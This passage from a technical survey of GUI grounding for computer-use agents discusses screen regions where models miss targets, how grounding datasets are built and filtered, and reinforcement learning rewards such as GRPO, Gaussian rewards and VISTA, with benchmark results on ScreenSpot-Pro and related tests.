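Random tokens provided 3.3 points of the 4.3-point gain. Selecting tokens by attention added one point, or about 16 of the benchmark's 1,581 questions. The second reading is better evidence that prefill matters than the attention measurements are, because it changes the computation and improves the result. It still doesn't show that decoding can't correct an error. Placing the instruction before the screenshot might provide some of the gain with less computation, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

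### Weak regions of the screen

A model's accuracy can also depend on where the target is. In *SCREENHAYSTACK*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with three conspicuous icons, such as a red five-pointed star. They placed each icon at every position in a 40 by 40 grid on ten large screenshots, which gave 48,000 probes. A red star is hard to mistake for anything else, so these probes mainly test whether a model can locate a target it recognises.

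All five models had weak regions, but in different places. Qwen3-VL-32B was weak in a band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1 and UI-TARS were weaker towards the right. The first two columns of figures in the table describe the grid cells where each model hit fewer than 80% of the icons. The last two show each model's accuracy on real ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside and outside the worst fifth of its grid.

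| Model | Cells below 80%, share of grid, % | Accuracy in those cells, % | ScreenSpot-Pro, outside worst fifth, % | ScreenSpot-Pro, inside worst fifth, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.2 | 70.5 | 52.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6 | 19.5 | 54.7 | 47.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.3 | 66.5 | 49.0 | 34.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.8 | 64.8 | 40.9 | 30.6 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22.0 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 41.9 |

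The larger Qwen model did much worse on the icons than the smaller one, even though the smaller model was tested with a smaller star. A mismatch in coordinates may have contributed, because the prompt gave the image size in pixels, while Qwen3-VL normally uses coordinates from 0 to 1000.

Accuracy on real targets was 11.3 points lower on average in the weak regions. Part of this gap comes from the kinds of targets found there. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was about 7 points lower on text and 10 points lower on icons, but 16 points lower overall, because icons make up more of the targets in its weak regions. The published scores imply that about half the targets there are text, compared with about 65% elsewhere.

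To control for this, Li and colleagues moved the same targets by shifting the whole screenshot, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving targets into a weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and by 30.2 for GTA1. Moving them out raised it by 8.1 points. Shifts that kept a target in the same type of region changed accuracy by less than one point on average, so the shift itself did little harm. This is good evidence that position affects accuracy, although an agent wouldn't normally see a screenshot with its menu bar halfway down.

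The misses don't seem to come from a simple coordinate offset, which would push most of them in the same direction. The directions of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors varied even more inside its weak regions than outside. The edges of visual tokens don't explain the weak regions either. Qwen3-VL-8B was 5 points less accurate near those edges, but Qwen3-VL-32B was about a point more accurate.

### Adding examples where a model is weak

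Gaps in the training data are a more promising explanation. Menus, toolbars and dialog buttons appear in some parts of the screen much more often than in others, so a model may see few examples of them elsewhere. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on artificial examples with no targets in certain positions. They tested the models on the whole screen before and after adding examples in the missing positions.

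| Targets left out | Phi-3.5-Vision, % | With examples added, % | Qwen3-VL-8B, % | With examples added, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A range of horizontal positions | 76.9 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 97.3 |
| A range of vertical positions | 79.3 | 89.5 | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| A region defined by both | 53.9 | 82.2 | 77.4 | 94.1 |

The models performed better with a gap in one coordinate than with a region missing in both. The experiment shows that uneven training data can produce weak regions, but not that it caused the ones in existing models, whose training data is mostly private or mixed.

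Li and colleagues also tried the remedy on real data by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on Click-100k, a collection of about 101,000 interface examples. For the targeted version, they added 23,392 examples by cropping and padding some of the screenshots so that the targets fell in the model's weak regions. For the control version, they added the same number of examples with random crops.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro, % |
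|---|---|
| No further training | 50.3 |
| Click-100k | 59.5 |
| Click-100k with random crops | 60.4 |
| Click-100k with targets moved to weak regions | 61.5 |

Targeted crops beat random ones in all three runs, but by an average of only 1.1 points, or about 17 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on Click-100k added 9.2 points. Even with targeted crops, the model missed 38.5% of the targets, so uneven coverage probably explains only a small share of its errors on professional software.

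## Supervised training on labelled screenshots

Qwen3-VL-8B gained 9.2 points from supervised training on Click-100k. In this kind of training, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and learns to write the correct position. VLMs need this because the web pictures and captions they first learn from contain little information about position. For example, a page about LibreOffice may show a screenshot of Writer with the caption "The main window", which a model can learn to predict without finding any of the buttons.

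A grounding example consists of a screenshot, an instruction for one element, and that element's position as a box or a point. For the Align Right button, the instruction could be "Align the paragraph to the right", and the box would run from (600, 84) to (624, 108). If the model must answer with a point, the correct answer is the centre of the box, (612, 96). Whether the model answers with a point or a box matters little, since in *Phi-Ground Tech Report* a model that wrote points scored 30.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and models that wrote boxes scored between 29.4% and 30.4%.

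*Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) points out that most datasets represent actions as clicks on controls, so models trained on them learn much less about dragging or selecting text.

### Where the labels come from

Rendered web pages are the easiest source of labelled screenshots. A browser has to calculate where every element goes, so a program can save each element's box along with the screenshot. Microsoft's *Phi-Ground Tech Report* started with 2.6 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It kept at most 50 pages per site, because pages on the same site tend to look alike, and filtered out faulty or very simple pages. Taking one element from each remaining page left 10.5 million examples, about one for every 250 addresses.

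The Microsoft researchers also found that several web datasets had almost no buttons on the right side of the page, where there is often only a scroll bar. A model trained on this data could perform poorly in some screen regions, like those described in the previous section.

OS-Atlas took labels for desktop programs from accessibility trees. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did the same but found that desktop trees were often missing attributes. Apple's iOS restricts access to layout information, so Liu, Xie and colleagues labelled its screens with OmniParser, a model that draws boxes around interface elements but also makes mistakes. They also needed to reach new screens automatically. Exploration by VLMs didn't produce varied enough screens, and a simple program that chose actions at random covered far more of each interface.

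Synthesised interfaces have accurate bounding boxes because the program that draws the screen also records where each element is. Xie and colleagues built much of their Jedi dataset this way. For components such as sliders, they took sample code from design libraries and had a language model adapt it to particular uses, such as controlling an air conditioner. For layouts, they exported templates from the design tool Figma. They also extracted icons from public code, websites and installed programs.

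However, synthesised screens are often too simple. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* that Jedi has 7 labelled elements per screenshot, compared with 64 in their own dataset, GroundCUA. To build GroundCUA, a team of about 70 people carried out more than 10,000 everyday tasks in 87 open-source desktop programs and drew boxes around every visible element in the key screenshots. Each task took 60 to 90 minutes, including checks, for a total of at least 10,000 hours.

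Human labels have errors too. Feizi and colleagues examined training examples that their model still got wrong and found that many had more than one valid answer or inconsistent labels.

### Writing an instruction for each box

Most recent datasets use a VLM to write the instructions. The VLM doesn't need to be good at locating elements, because a program marks the known box on the screenshot, adds an enlarged crop, and prompts the VLM to describe the element. GPT-4o wrote Microsoft's descriptions this way, although it had located only 0.8% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro.

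The descriptions cover an element's appearance, function and position. For an Align Right button, they might be "the icon with lines that all end at the right", "align the paragraph to the right" and "the button between Centre and Justify". Microsoft combined the three kinds at random. In GroundCUA's training set, half the instructions name or describe the element directly, 35% give its function and 15% give its position relative to a neighbour. Templates can generate the position instructions because the neighbours have labels too.

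Feizi and colleagues compared these instruction types by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100,000 examples of one type at a time. Functional instructions gave the highest average over five benchmarks, 56.6%, and spatial ones the lowest, 47.5%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the scores were 43.0% and 20.5%, respectively. The researchers suggest that functional instructions do well because they resemble those in the benchmarks. Training on a single type also made models sensitive to phrasing. A model trained only on descriptions lost about 4% on ScreenSpot-Pro without an opening phrase introducing the description.

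*BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this sensitivity to wording by training a model both to find the position an instruction describes and to write an instruction for a given position. Given four equivalent wordings for each OSWorld-G target, the model succeeded with only some of the wordings for 14.8% of targets, compared with 17.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B, the model it was built from. The new model also had more interface data and reinforcement learning, so the two-way training may explain only part of this small improvement.

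An error analysis in *Phi-Ground Tech Report* suggests that many misses depend on how the instruction describes the target. A Microsoft model with 4 billion parameters missed 951 of 1,534 ScreenSpot-Pro targets. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote longer descriptions of those targets, the model hit 292 of them. The model hit another 236 when o4-mini could see the correct box and experts corrected its descriptions, and 88 more after up to seven rewordings. The remaining 335 targets, 22% of the total, are the most likely to be failures of localisation. Each round retried only the remaining misses, so some of the recovered hits may have been luck.

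### Removing bad labels

The Baidu team estimated that nearly 40% of public examples had substantial faults, which is why filtering matters. Xie and colleagues ran UI-TARS-72B on examples from SeeClick and OS-Atlas and kept those where its prediction agreed with the label. This removes many wrong boxes, but it also removes correct examples that UI-TARS couldn't solve, which may be the most useful ones for training.

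Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POINTS-GUI-G*, compared each labelled box with the elements that OmniParser detected:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{area}(B\cap D_i)}{\operatorname{area}(B)}$$

B is the labelled box and each Dᵢ is a detected box. A labelled box on an empty part of the page scores 0, and one completely covered by a detected element scores at least 1. The researchers discarded examples that scored below a threshold. The formula doesn't take the instruction into account, so an example that pairs "Align Right" with the Justify button would still pass.

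Zhao and colleagues also removed examples that were too easy. One part of their difficulty measure divides the screen into a grid and calculates the entropy of the elements' positions:

$$H=-\sum_g p_g\log p_g$$

Here p_g is the share of elements in grid cell g. The value is 0 if all elements are in one cell and about 1.39 if they are spread evenly over four cells. The full measure also rises with the number of elements, so crowded, spread-out screens count as hard.

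### From SeeClick to GroundCUA

The table shows the size of each main dataset and the ScreenSpot-Pro score of a model trained on it. The models have 7 billion parameters, except SeeClick, which has 9.6 billion. Feizi and colleagues report the element and screenshot counts for every dataset except ScaleCUA, whose first figure counts training examples.

| Dataset | Main source of labels | Elements | Screenshots | ScreenSpot-Pro, % |
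|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick (2024) | Web pages | 3 million | 270,000 | 1.1 |
| UGround (2024) | Web pages | 9 million | 773,000 | 31.1 |
| OS-Atlas (2024) | Web pages and accessibility trees | 14.5 million | 1.85 million | 18.9 |
| Jedi (2025) | Synthesised interfaces | 4 million | 575,000 | 39.5 |
| ScaleCUA (2025) | Automatic collection and experts | 17.1 million | Over 2 million | 47.9 |
| GroundCUA (2025) | People | 3.56 million | 56,000 | 50.2 |

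The counts are approximate. For example, Liu and colleagues list 763,000 elements for SeeClick, while Feizi and colleagues list 3 million. Dataset size is a poor guide to the score, since OS-Atlas is larger than UGround but did worse, and GroundCUA did best with the fewest screenshots. But the models also differ in design and training.

### The same model before and after training

Comparisons between training sets are fairer when the base model is the same. Three of these datasets have results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The second column gives the approximate number of interface examples used for each result.

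| Training data | Examples | ScreenSpot-V2, % | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | OSWorld-G, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 80.9 | 25.9 | 27.3 |
| Jedi and older datasets | 9 million | 88.6 | 36.1 | 50.9 |
| ScaleCUA | 17.1 million | 89.2 | 42.3 | 54.3 |
| GroundCUA | 700,000 | 87.3 | 48.6 | 62.2 |

All three improved the model substantially, especially on the two harder tests. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. Feizi and colleagues measured 16.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the base model, but 29.0% in what they call agent mode, without further training. Training on GroundCUA raised the score almost 20 points above the 29.0%.

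Zhao and colleagues, from Tencent's WeChat division, started with POINTS-1.5, a base model with minimal grounding ability. They replaced its language model with Qwen3-8B and trained the resulting model on 13 open datasets and their own synthetic screens. A language model wrote some of these screens in HTML to imitate professional software. Others showed several overlapping windows on a desktop.

Earlier versions of POINTS kept the vision encoder's weights frozen during training. Zhao and colleagues trained the encoder as well and report substantial gains, probably because it had seen few interfaces before. The finished model scored 59.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 66.0% on OSWorld-G, compared with 49.9% and 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size. Its scores include the effect of a final stage of reinforcement learning, but they show that a model can develop good grounding even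 if it starts without it.

### Quantity, quality and resolution

More data helps, with diminishing returns. Xie and colleagues trained on 10% to 100% of Jedi with the number of training steps fixed, and accuracy was still rising at 100%. Mixing icons, components and layouts gave steadier gains than adding more of one type. On the larger ScaleCUA dataset, Liu and colleagues found a roughly logarithmic trend, in which each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. On ScreenSpot-Pro, half the data was enough for a competitive score.

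The best evidence on quality comes from Feizi and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately on 100,000 examples from each of five datasets, with identical settings. The model trained on GroundCUA had a clearly higher average score across four benchmarks than those trained on UGround, OS-Atlas, Jedi or Aguvis (also collected automatically). Quantity can't explain that result, but GroundCUA differs from the other datasets in several ways. It has more careful labels, denser screens, smaller targets and larger images, and it contains only desktop software, which is all that two of the four benchmarks test. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

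Other experiments changed one thing at a time. The next table shows their results on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Study | Change | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phi-Ground Tech Report* | 15 image crops instead of 6 | 18.7 | 30.6 |
| *Phi-Ground Tech Report* | Randomly shrunken screenshots | 24.8 | 32.8 |
| *Phi-Ground Tech Report* | Instruction before the screenshot | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| *Phi-Ground Tech Report* | Web targets spread evenly over the page | 31.5 | 33.1 |
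| Liu and colleagues | Cropped and combined screenshots added | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Training at 2K instead of 1080p | 42.3 | 45.5 |

The largest gains in the table come from changes to image size and target size. Using more crops increases the number of visual tokens. For random shrinking, the Microsoft researchers pasted a smaller copy of each screenshot onto a white canvas, which made the targets as small as those on a very large screen. Neither change made much difference on ScreenSpot-V2.

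Putting the instruction before the screenshot, the alternative to Re-Prefill suggested in the previous section, takes less compute. It added 2.9 points with 15 crops and 4.1 with 6. These gains are not far from the 4.3 points Re-Prefill added for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the models and scores differ too much for a direct comparison.

Spreading the web targets evenly is a less certain improvement. It added 1.6 points (about 25 questions) on ScreenSpot-Pro but slightly lowered the scores on the other two tests.

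Training and test images should also be similar in size. Zhao and colleagues first trained their model on images of up to 2000 by 2000 pixels but tested it with no size limit, and it did poorly on ScreenSpot-Pro. Shrinking the test images to the training limit and raising the training limit both helped, and they report a gain of more than 10 points from the two changes. Shrinking an image removes detail, so the improvement from shrinking suggests that unfamiliar image sizes were themselves a problem, perhaps because of the unfamiliar position numbers described earlier.

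When trained at 2K, the ScaleCUA model scored 45.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which narrowed its gap with the GroundCUA model from about 6 points to about 3. The GroundCUA model still needed far fewer training examples.

Liu and colleagues also found that pixel coordinates outperformed normalised ones, 42.3% to 37.9%, which they attribute to pixels being more precise. A simpler explanation is that their base model, Qwen2.5-VL, had already learned to use pixels.

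### Forgetting other skills

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can weaken what it already knew. The Microsoft researchers measured this by specialising a model in Photoshop. The main training used 5 million examples, and the later fine-tuning used 200,000. The last column shows results on their own Photoshop test.

| Where Photoshop examples appeared | ScreenSpot-V2, % | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | Photoshop, % |
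|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 86.1 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| Main training, 0.5% | 86.2 | 32.7 | 71.8 |
| Later fine-tuning, 24% | 84.4 | 30.7 | 74.2 |
| Both, 0.5% and then 12% | 85.8 | 34.2 | 74.8 |

Introducing Photoshop data only in the later stage improved the specialised score but lowered general test scores by 2 to 3 points. Including a small amount of it in the main training as well largely prevented that drop. The benefit for Photoshop itself is less certain, because the model trained on Photoshop data in both stages beat the one that saw it only in the later stage by just 0.6 points.

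Interface training can also weaken abilities such as mathematical reasoning about images, so developers mix in general image tasks. Liu and colleagues found that as they added general data, interface scores gradually fell while general scores rose to a peak at a general-data ratio of about 75%. They chose ratios of 25% for their model with 3 billion parameters, 50% for 7 billion and 75% for 32 billion, reasoning that larger models can retain more of both interface and general skills.

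### Unfamiliar and overlapping software

Training on open-source programs carries over to commercial ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which includes Photoshop and AutoCAD, rose from 26.8% to 50.2% after training on GroundCUA. Some of the commercial programs closely resemble open-source ones, as Microsoft Office resembles LibreOffice. Feizi and colleagues do not determine how much the gains depend on this similarity.

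Training on desktop software helped much less on phones and websites. On ScreenSpot-V2, which includes both, the same model's score rose only from 88.8% to 89.3%, and it still did worse on websites than competing models.

Overlap between training and test software makes some results look better than they are. Of GroundCUA's 87 applications, 83 come from the UI-Vision benchmark, and *CUA-Suite* (2026) presents the two as parts of one collection. After supervised training, Feizi and colleagues' larger model scored 58.7% on UI-Vision, 34 points ahead of Jedi's, but its lead on ScreenSpot-Pro was 11 points. The researchers say they couldn't completely separate the two sets.

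With 100,000 functional examples, their smaller model averaged 63.9% on the other four benchmarks and 27.6% on UI-Vision. With the full mix of 700,000, the first figure rose by less than 5 points and the second by more than 30. The greater variety of instructions may have helped, but familiar software probably explains much of the UI-Vision gain. Later models such as POINTS-GUI-G and BiGrounder also train on GroundCUA, so the same caution applies to their UI-Vision scores.

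Some of Jedi's training screenshots come from agents' runs on OSWorld, which also supplied the screenshots for the OSWorld-G benchmark. This shared source may help explain why Jedi improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B by 24 points on OSWorld-G but only 10 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Grounding data in general models

Developers of general models increasingly include interface data in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues write that several models receive it during pre-training or supervised fine-tuning, but that most of the data is private. Published scores give only indirect evidence of its effect. Xie and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 27.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 49.9%. The newer general model thus matched the score the older one reached after special training on ScaleCUA or GroundCUA. The newer model's different design and slightly larger size may explain some of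 the improvement.

Specialised training still helps these newer models, as the Click-100k result shows. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 4.5 million examples, mainly from ScaleCUA and GroundCUA, and the model scored 66.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro after reinforcement learning.

Developers of closed models disclose much less about their data. The launch announcements for Claude's computer use and for Operator gave only the few details mentioned earlier, and Xie and colleagues describe Operator's training data as unpublished. Microsoft has disclosed more about Phi-Ground, including each dataset's share of the training data, of which Common Crawl pages make up 60%. According to *Phi-Ground*, the company uses the technology in Windows Copilot to highlight controls for users.

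## Reinforcement learning from clicks that hit or miss

In reinforcement learning, a model tries its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Grounding suits this method because a program can check every click against the target's box, so nobody has to judge the answers.

Supervised training usually teaches the model to copy one point, the centre of the box. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GTA1* that this doesn't match the task, since any point inside the box is right. On the Align Right button, a click at (606, 100) works as well as one at the centre, (612, 96). Cross-entropy penalises every digit that differs from the centre's, whereas a reward for hits gives both clicks the same score.

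### Group relative policy optimisation

Most grounding models trained this way use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The model reads a screenshot and an instruction and produces a group of clicks, often eight. It picks each token at random according to its probability, so the clicks can differ. A program then gives each click a reward r, in the simplest case 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and calculates its advantage:

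$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

G is the number of clicks in the group and std is the standard deviation. If two of eight clicks hit, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. If only one click hits, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

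The model's weights change to increase this quantity:

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here ρᵢ is the click's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model produced it. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so if a hit started with a probability of 10%, raising that probability past 12% doesn't increase the objective any further. This stops one lucky click from changing the model too much. The last term penalises drift from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu give it a weight β of 0.04, while GTA1 leaves it out.

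If all eight clicks miss or all eight hit, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. *VISTA* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2026) found that fewer than 5% of groups in ordinary GRPO training contained both hits and misses. Coordinates are short, and a model often writes nearly the same ones eight times. Most of the other groups were probably all hits, because the base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, already hit the target in 82% of a sample of 250 training examples.

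One remedy is to choose training examples by how often the model gets them right. Zhao and colleagues had their model try each example eight times and kept those with a success rate between 0% and 75%. Shi and colleagues kept examples that their model got right one to three times out of four. This saves computation, but it can remove the hardest examples, whose targets a model may never hit by chance.

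### A reward that rises towards the target

Another remedy is to give partial credit for near misses. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, use a Gaussian reward, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the centre of the target:

$$R_{\text{point}}=\exp\left(-\frac12\left[\frac{(x-c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{(y-c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma_x=0.5\,w,\quad \sigma_y=0.5\,h$$

The model predicts a box centred at (x, y), and the target has centre (c_x, c_y), width w and height h. The curve is wider for larger elements, so the reward allows larger errors on a panel than on an icon. For the 24-pixel Align Right button, σ is 12 pixels in both directions. The table compares this reward with the plain hit reward.

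| Predicted centre | Where it lands | Hit reward | Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (612, 96) | Centre of Align Right | 1 | 1.00 |
| (601, 85) | Near a corner of Align Right | 1 | 0.43 |
| (626, 96) | Justify, two pixels past the edge | 0 | 0.51 |
| (662, 96) | 50 pixels from the centre | 0 | 0.0002 |

GUI-G² adds a second reward for the overlap between the bell curves of the predicted and target boxes. This reward falls more slowly with distance. If the predicted box is the right size, the ½ in the formula becomes ⅛, and a centre 50 pixels off still earns 0.11. Tang and colleagues write that the rewards give clear guidance even when predictions are far from the target. This seems too optimistic for small buttons, since both rewards are practically zero at 300 pixels.

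The third row of the table shows a more serious problem, which is that a click on the wrong button earns more than a valid click near the corner of the right one. This happens because the formula ignores what lies next to the target. Tang and colleagues justify the curve with data showing that human clicks cluster around the centres of elements, but where people tend to click doesn't affect which clicks a button accepts.

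Even so, when Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the method on about 100,000 examples, its score rose from 27.6% to 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 88.8% to 93.3% on ScreenSpot-V2. The "24.7%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to UI-TARS-72B's 38.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difference of 9.4 percentage points.

### Several candidates or a plain hit reward

InfiGUI-G1, also from 2025, tries to make a hit more likely by exploring several candidate answers. Suppose each guess has a 2% chance of hitting a difficult target, independently of the others. Eight guesses would all miss 85% of the time, but 32 would all miss 52% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the guesses are close together, so the candidates need to be spread out. Shi and colleagues list the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 51.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 93.5% on ScreenSpot-V2, slightly ahead of GUI-G².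 The 3-billion-parameter version scored 45.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 36.4% for a GUI-G² model of the same size.

GTA1 uses the plain hit reward, and its model outputs only a point. Yang and colleagues trained two models on 70,000 examples. Training the smaller one took about two days on 16 H100 chips.

| Model after training | Base model | ScreenSpot-Pro before, % | After, % | ScreenSpot-V2 before, % | After, % |
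|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 42.0 | 50.1 | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| GTA1-32B | OpenCUA-32B | 55.3 | 63.6 | 93.4 | 95.2 |

The smaller model's gain on ScreenSpot-Pro is uncertain. Yang and colleagues measured its base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, at 42.0%, but Shi and colleagues list it at 49.6%. Starting from 49.6% would reduce the gain from 8.1 points to half a point. The larger model's gain of 8.3 points is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Yang and colleagues' own test of the base model.

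These comparisons don't show which reward is best, since the models and data differ. Shi and colleagues tested three rewards on the same model, a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that had already undergone supervised training.

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | Average of five benchmarks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 60.2 | 67.6 |
| With hit reward | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| With reward falling with distance from the centre | 62.7 | 69.6 |
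| With Gaussian reward | 63.5 | 70.8 |

Each of the three rewards helped, and the Gaussian one beat the plain one by only 0.3 points. However, Shi and colleagues had selected examples that the model sometimes hit and sometimes missed, where a hit reward already works. A graded reward might help more with a weaker model that misses most targets.

A reward based on distance can also fail to match whether a click hits its target. For the model that chooses actions, Zhang and colleagues give a click full credit within a fixed distance of the labelled point, half credit within a larger distance, and none beyond that. A click near the end of a wide search field could therefore earn nothing, even though it would put the cursor in the field.

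### The newest models

VISTA, published in June 2026, changes the images instead of the reward. Qiu and colleagues crop a screenshot in eight ways, each keeping 90% of its width and height and the whole target. The model clicks once on each crop, and the eight clicks form a group. The target's coordinates differ between crops. A target centred at 500 on the 0 to 1000 scale moves to 556 when the crop removes the right edge and to 444 when it removes the left edge. A model that gives the same answer for every crop will therefore hit a small target in some crops and miss it in others.

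This raised the share of groups with both hits and misses from under 5% to around 20%. But it made the model's output format less stable, so Qiu and colleagues added the correct answer as an extra example to imitate, only in groups where at least one of the model's own clicks hit. When they added it to every group, ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy fell from 64.3% to 57.8%. In a group where every click misses, the standard deviation is zero, so dividing by it (plus a tiny constant) gives the added answer an enormous advantage.

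The next table shows ScreenSpot-Pro scores from the same study.

| Base model | No further training, % | Ordinary GRPO, % | VISTA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.6 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.3 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.6 | 71.7 | 72.9 |

VISTA's advantage over ordinary GRPO is only 1 to 2 points, and training takes about 25% longer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the mixed groups alone added 0.9 points, while cropping the images without mixing different crops in a group added 0.6. So four times as many useful groups made little difference to the final score. Wasted groups seem to use up computation more than they limit what the model can learn, at least for a model that already hits most of its training targets.

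Ordinary GRPO also added much less to the Qwen3.5 models than to Qwen3-VL-8B. The newer models may already have had similar training, though this can't be confirmed from Alibaba's published scores. Their starting scores are also uncertain. Tian and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-4B at 55.0%, five points lower than Qiu and colleagues did, a difference larger than the gain from either method.

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) reports some of the highest scores among open models. UI-Venus-2-9B reached 73.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Venus-2-27B reached 74.1%. Only the specialised Qwen-UI-Agent-27B scored higher in the report's comparison, with 76.6%. All three are below the 82.3% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.8 without tools.

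The Ant Group team first trained the models on recorded tasks, then used reinforcement learning separately for grounding, CAPTCHAs, phones, websites and desktop computers, and finally combined the five specialised models into one. The larger model started from Qwen3.6-27B, and the whole process raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score by 8.9 points from 65.2%. On a version of OSWorld-G with clearer instructions, the gain was only 2.2 points. The report doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other stages.

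### Reasoning before the click

The first models of this kind, UI-R1 and GUI-R1, followed DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. In the usual training method, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the model writes its reasoning and then the coordinates, and receives one reward for following this format and another for hitting the target. UI-R1 also rewards the right type of action, and GUI-R1 uses one set of actions across platforms.

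The success of these models doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because the hit reward alone could explain it. According to Shi and colleagues, UI-R1's experiments found the written reasoning redundant. Yang and colleagues report that work on GUI-G1, another 2025 model, found that reasoning wasn't needed for grounding and could even make it less accurate.

GUI-G1-3B scored 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and InfiGUI-R1-3B, whose training emphasises reasoning, scored 35.7%. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but a 1.4-point difference between models with different training is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

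In a more direct experiment, Yang and colleagues' *GTA1* compares versions trained with and without reasoning, and with and without an extra reward for predicting the target's box accurately. That reward is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover.

| Rewards | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | ScreenSpot-V2, % | OSWorld-G, clearer instructions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
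| Hit only | 50.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |
| Hit and reasoning | 46.9 | 93.2 | 67.0 |
| Hit and box | 42.2 | 89.2 | 59.2 |
| Hit, box and reasoning | 44.5 | 89.3 | 59.9 |

Reasoning lowered the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 3.2 points without the box reward but raised it by 2.3 points with that reward. The other differences were below one point. Yang and colleagues call the effect of reasoning minimal and suspect that models with and without reasoning succeed on different examples because training is unstable. The change in the effect's direction supports their view, so the experiment is better evidence that reasoning doesn't help than that it does harm.

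The box reward was more clearly harmful, lowering every score by 2 to 9 points. To earn it, the model must find all four edges of an element, which a click doesn't require. GUI-G1 rewards both hits and box overlap and accounts for the element's size, to stop the model from earning rewards with badly sized boxes. This problem doesn't arise when a model outputs only a point.

Reasoning did help in a test with whole tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, and gave it the goal and its earlier steps along with the current instruction. The model located elements in the recorded tasks about as accurately with reasoning as without it. But on AndroidWorld, where an agent operates a live phone system, reasoning raised the success rate from 39% to 44%. Yang and colleagues present this as a benefit for grounding in changing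 environments. Since location accuracy hardly changed, reasoning more likely helped the model decide what to do.

The results on the relational instructions discussed earlier partly fit this explanation. Written reasoning helped UI-TARS with these instructions but didn't help GTA1, which had learned to answer directly. Reasoning therefore appears useful when the target isn't obvious from the instruction and the model has learned to use reasoning. If a planner has already named the button, reasoning mostly adds delay. In line with this, UI-Venus-2 has reasoning turned off for grounding tests and on for agent tasks.

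### Compared with supervised training on the same examples

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B both ways, apparently on the same set of about 120,000 examples. Supervised training raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 54.6% to 59.8%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 63.4%. GRPO's lead of 3.6 points amounts to about 57 questions. On ScreenSpot-V2, GRPO led by 1.6 points. Showing the supervised model cropped screenshots narrowed the ScreenSpot-Pro gap only slightly, to 2.9 points.

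The two methods used equal amounts of data but not equal computation, because GRPO has to produce and score eight answers for each example. The comparison also doesn't show how much better the supervised model could have been with other settings, or with random points inside the box as the correct answers. Training on random points would be a useful test of Yang and colleagues' argument about copying the centre.

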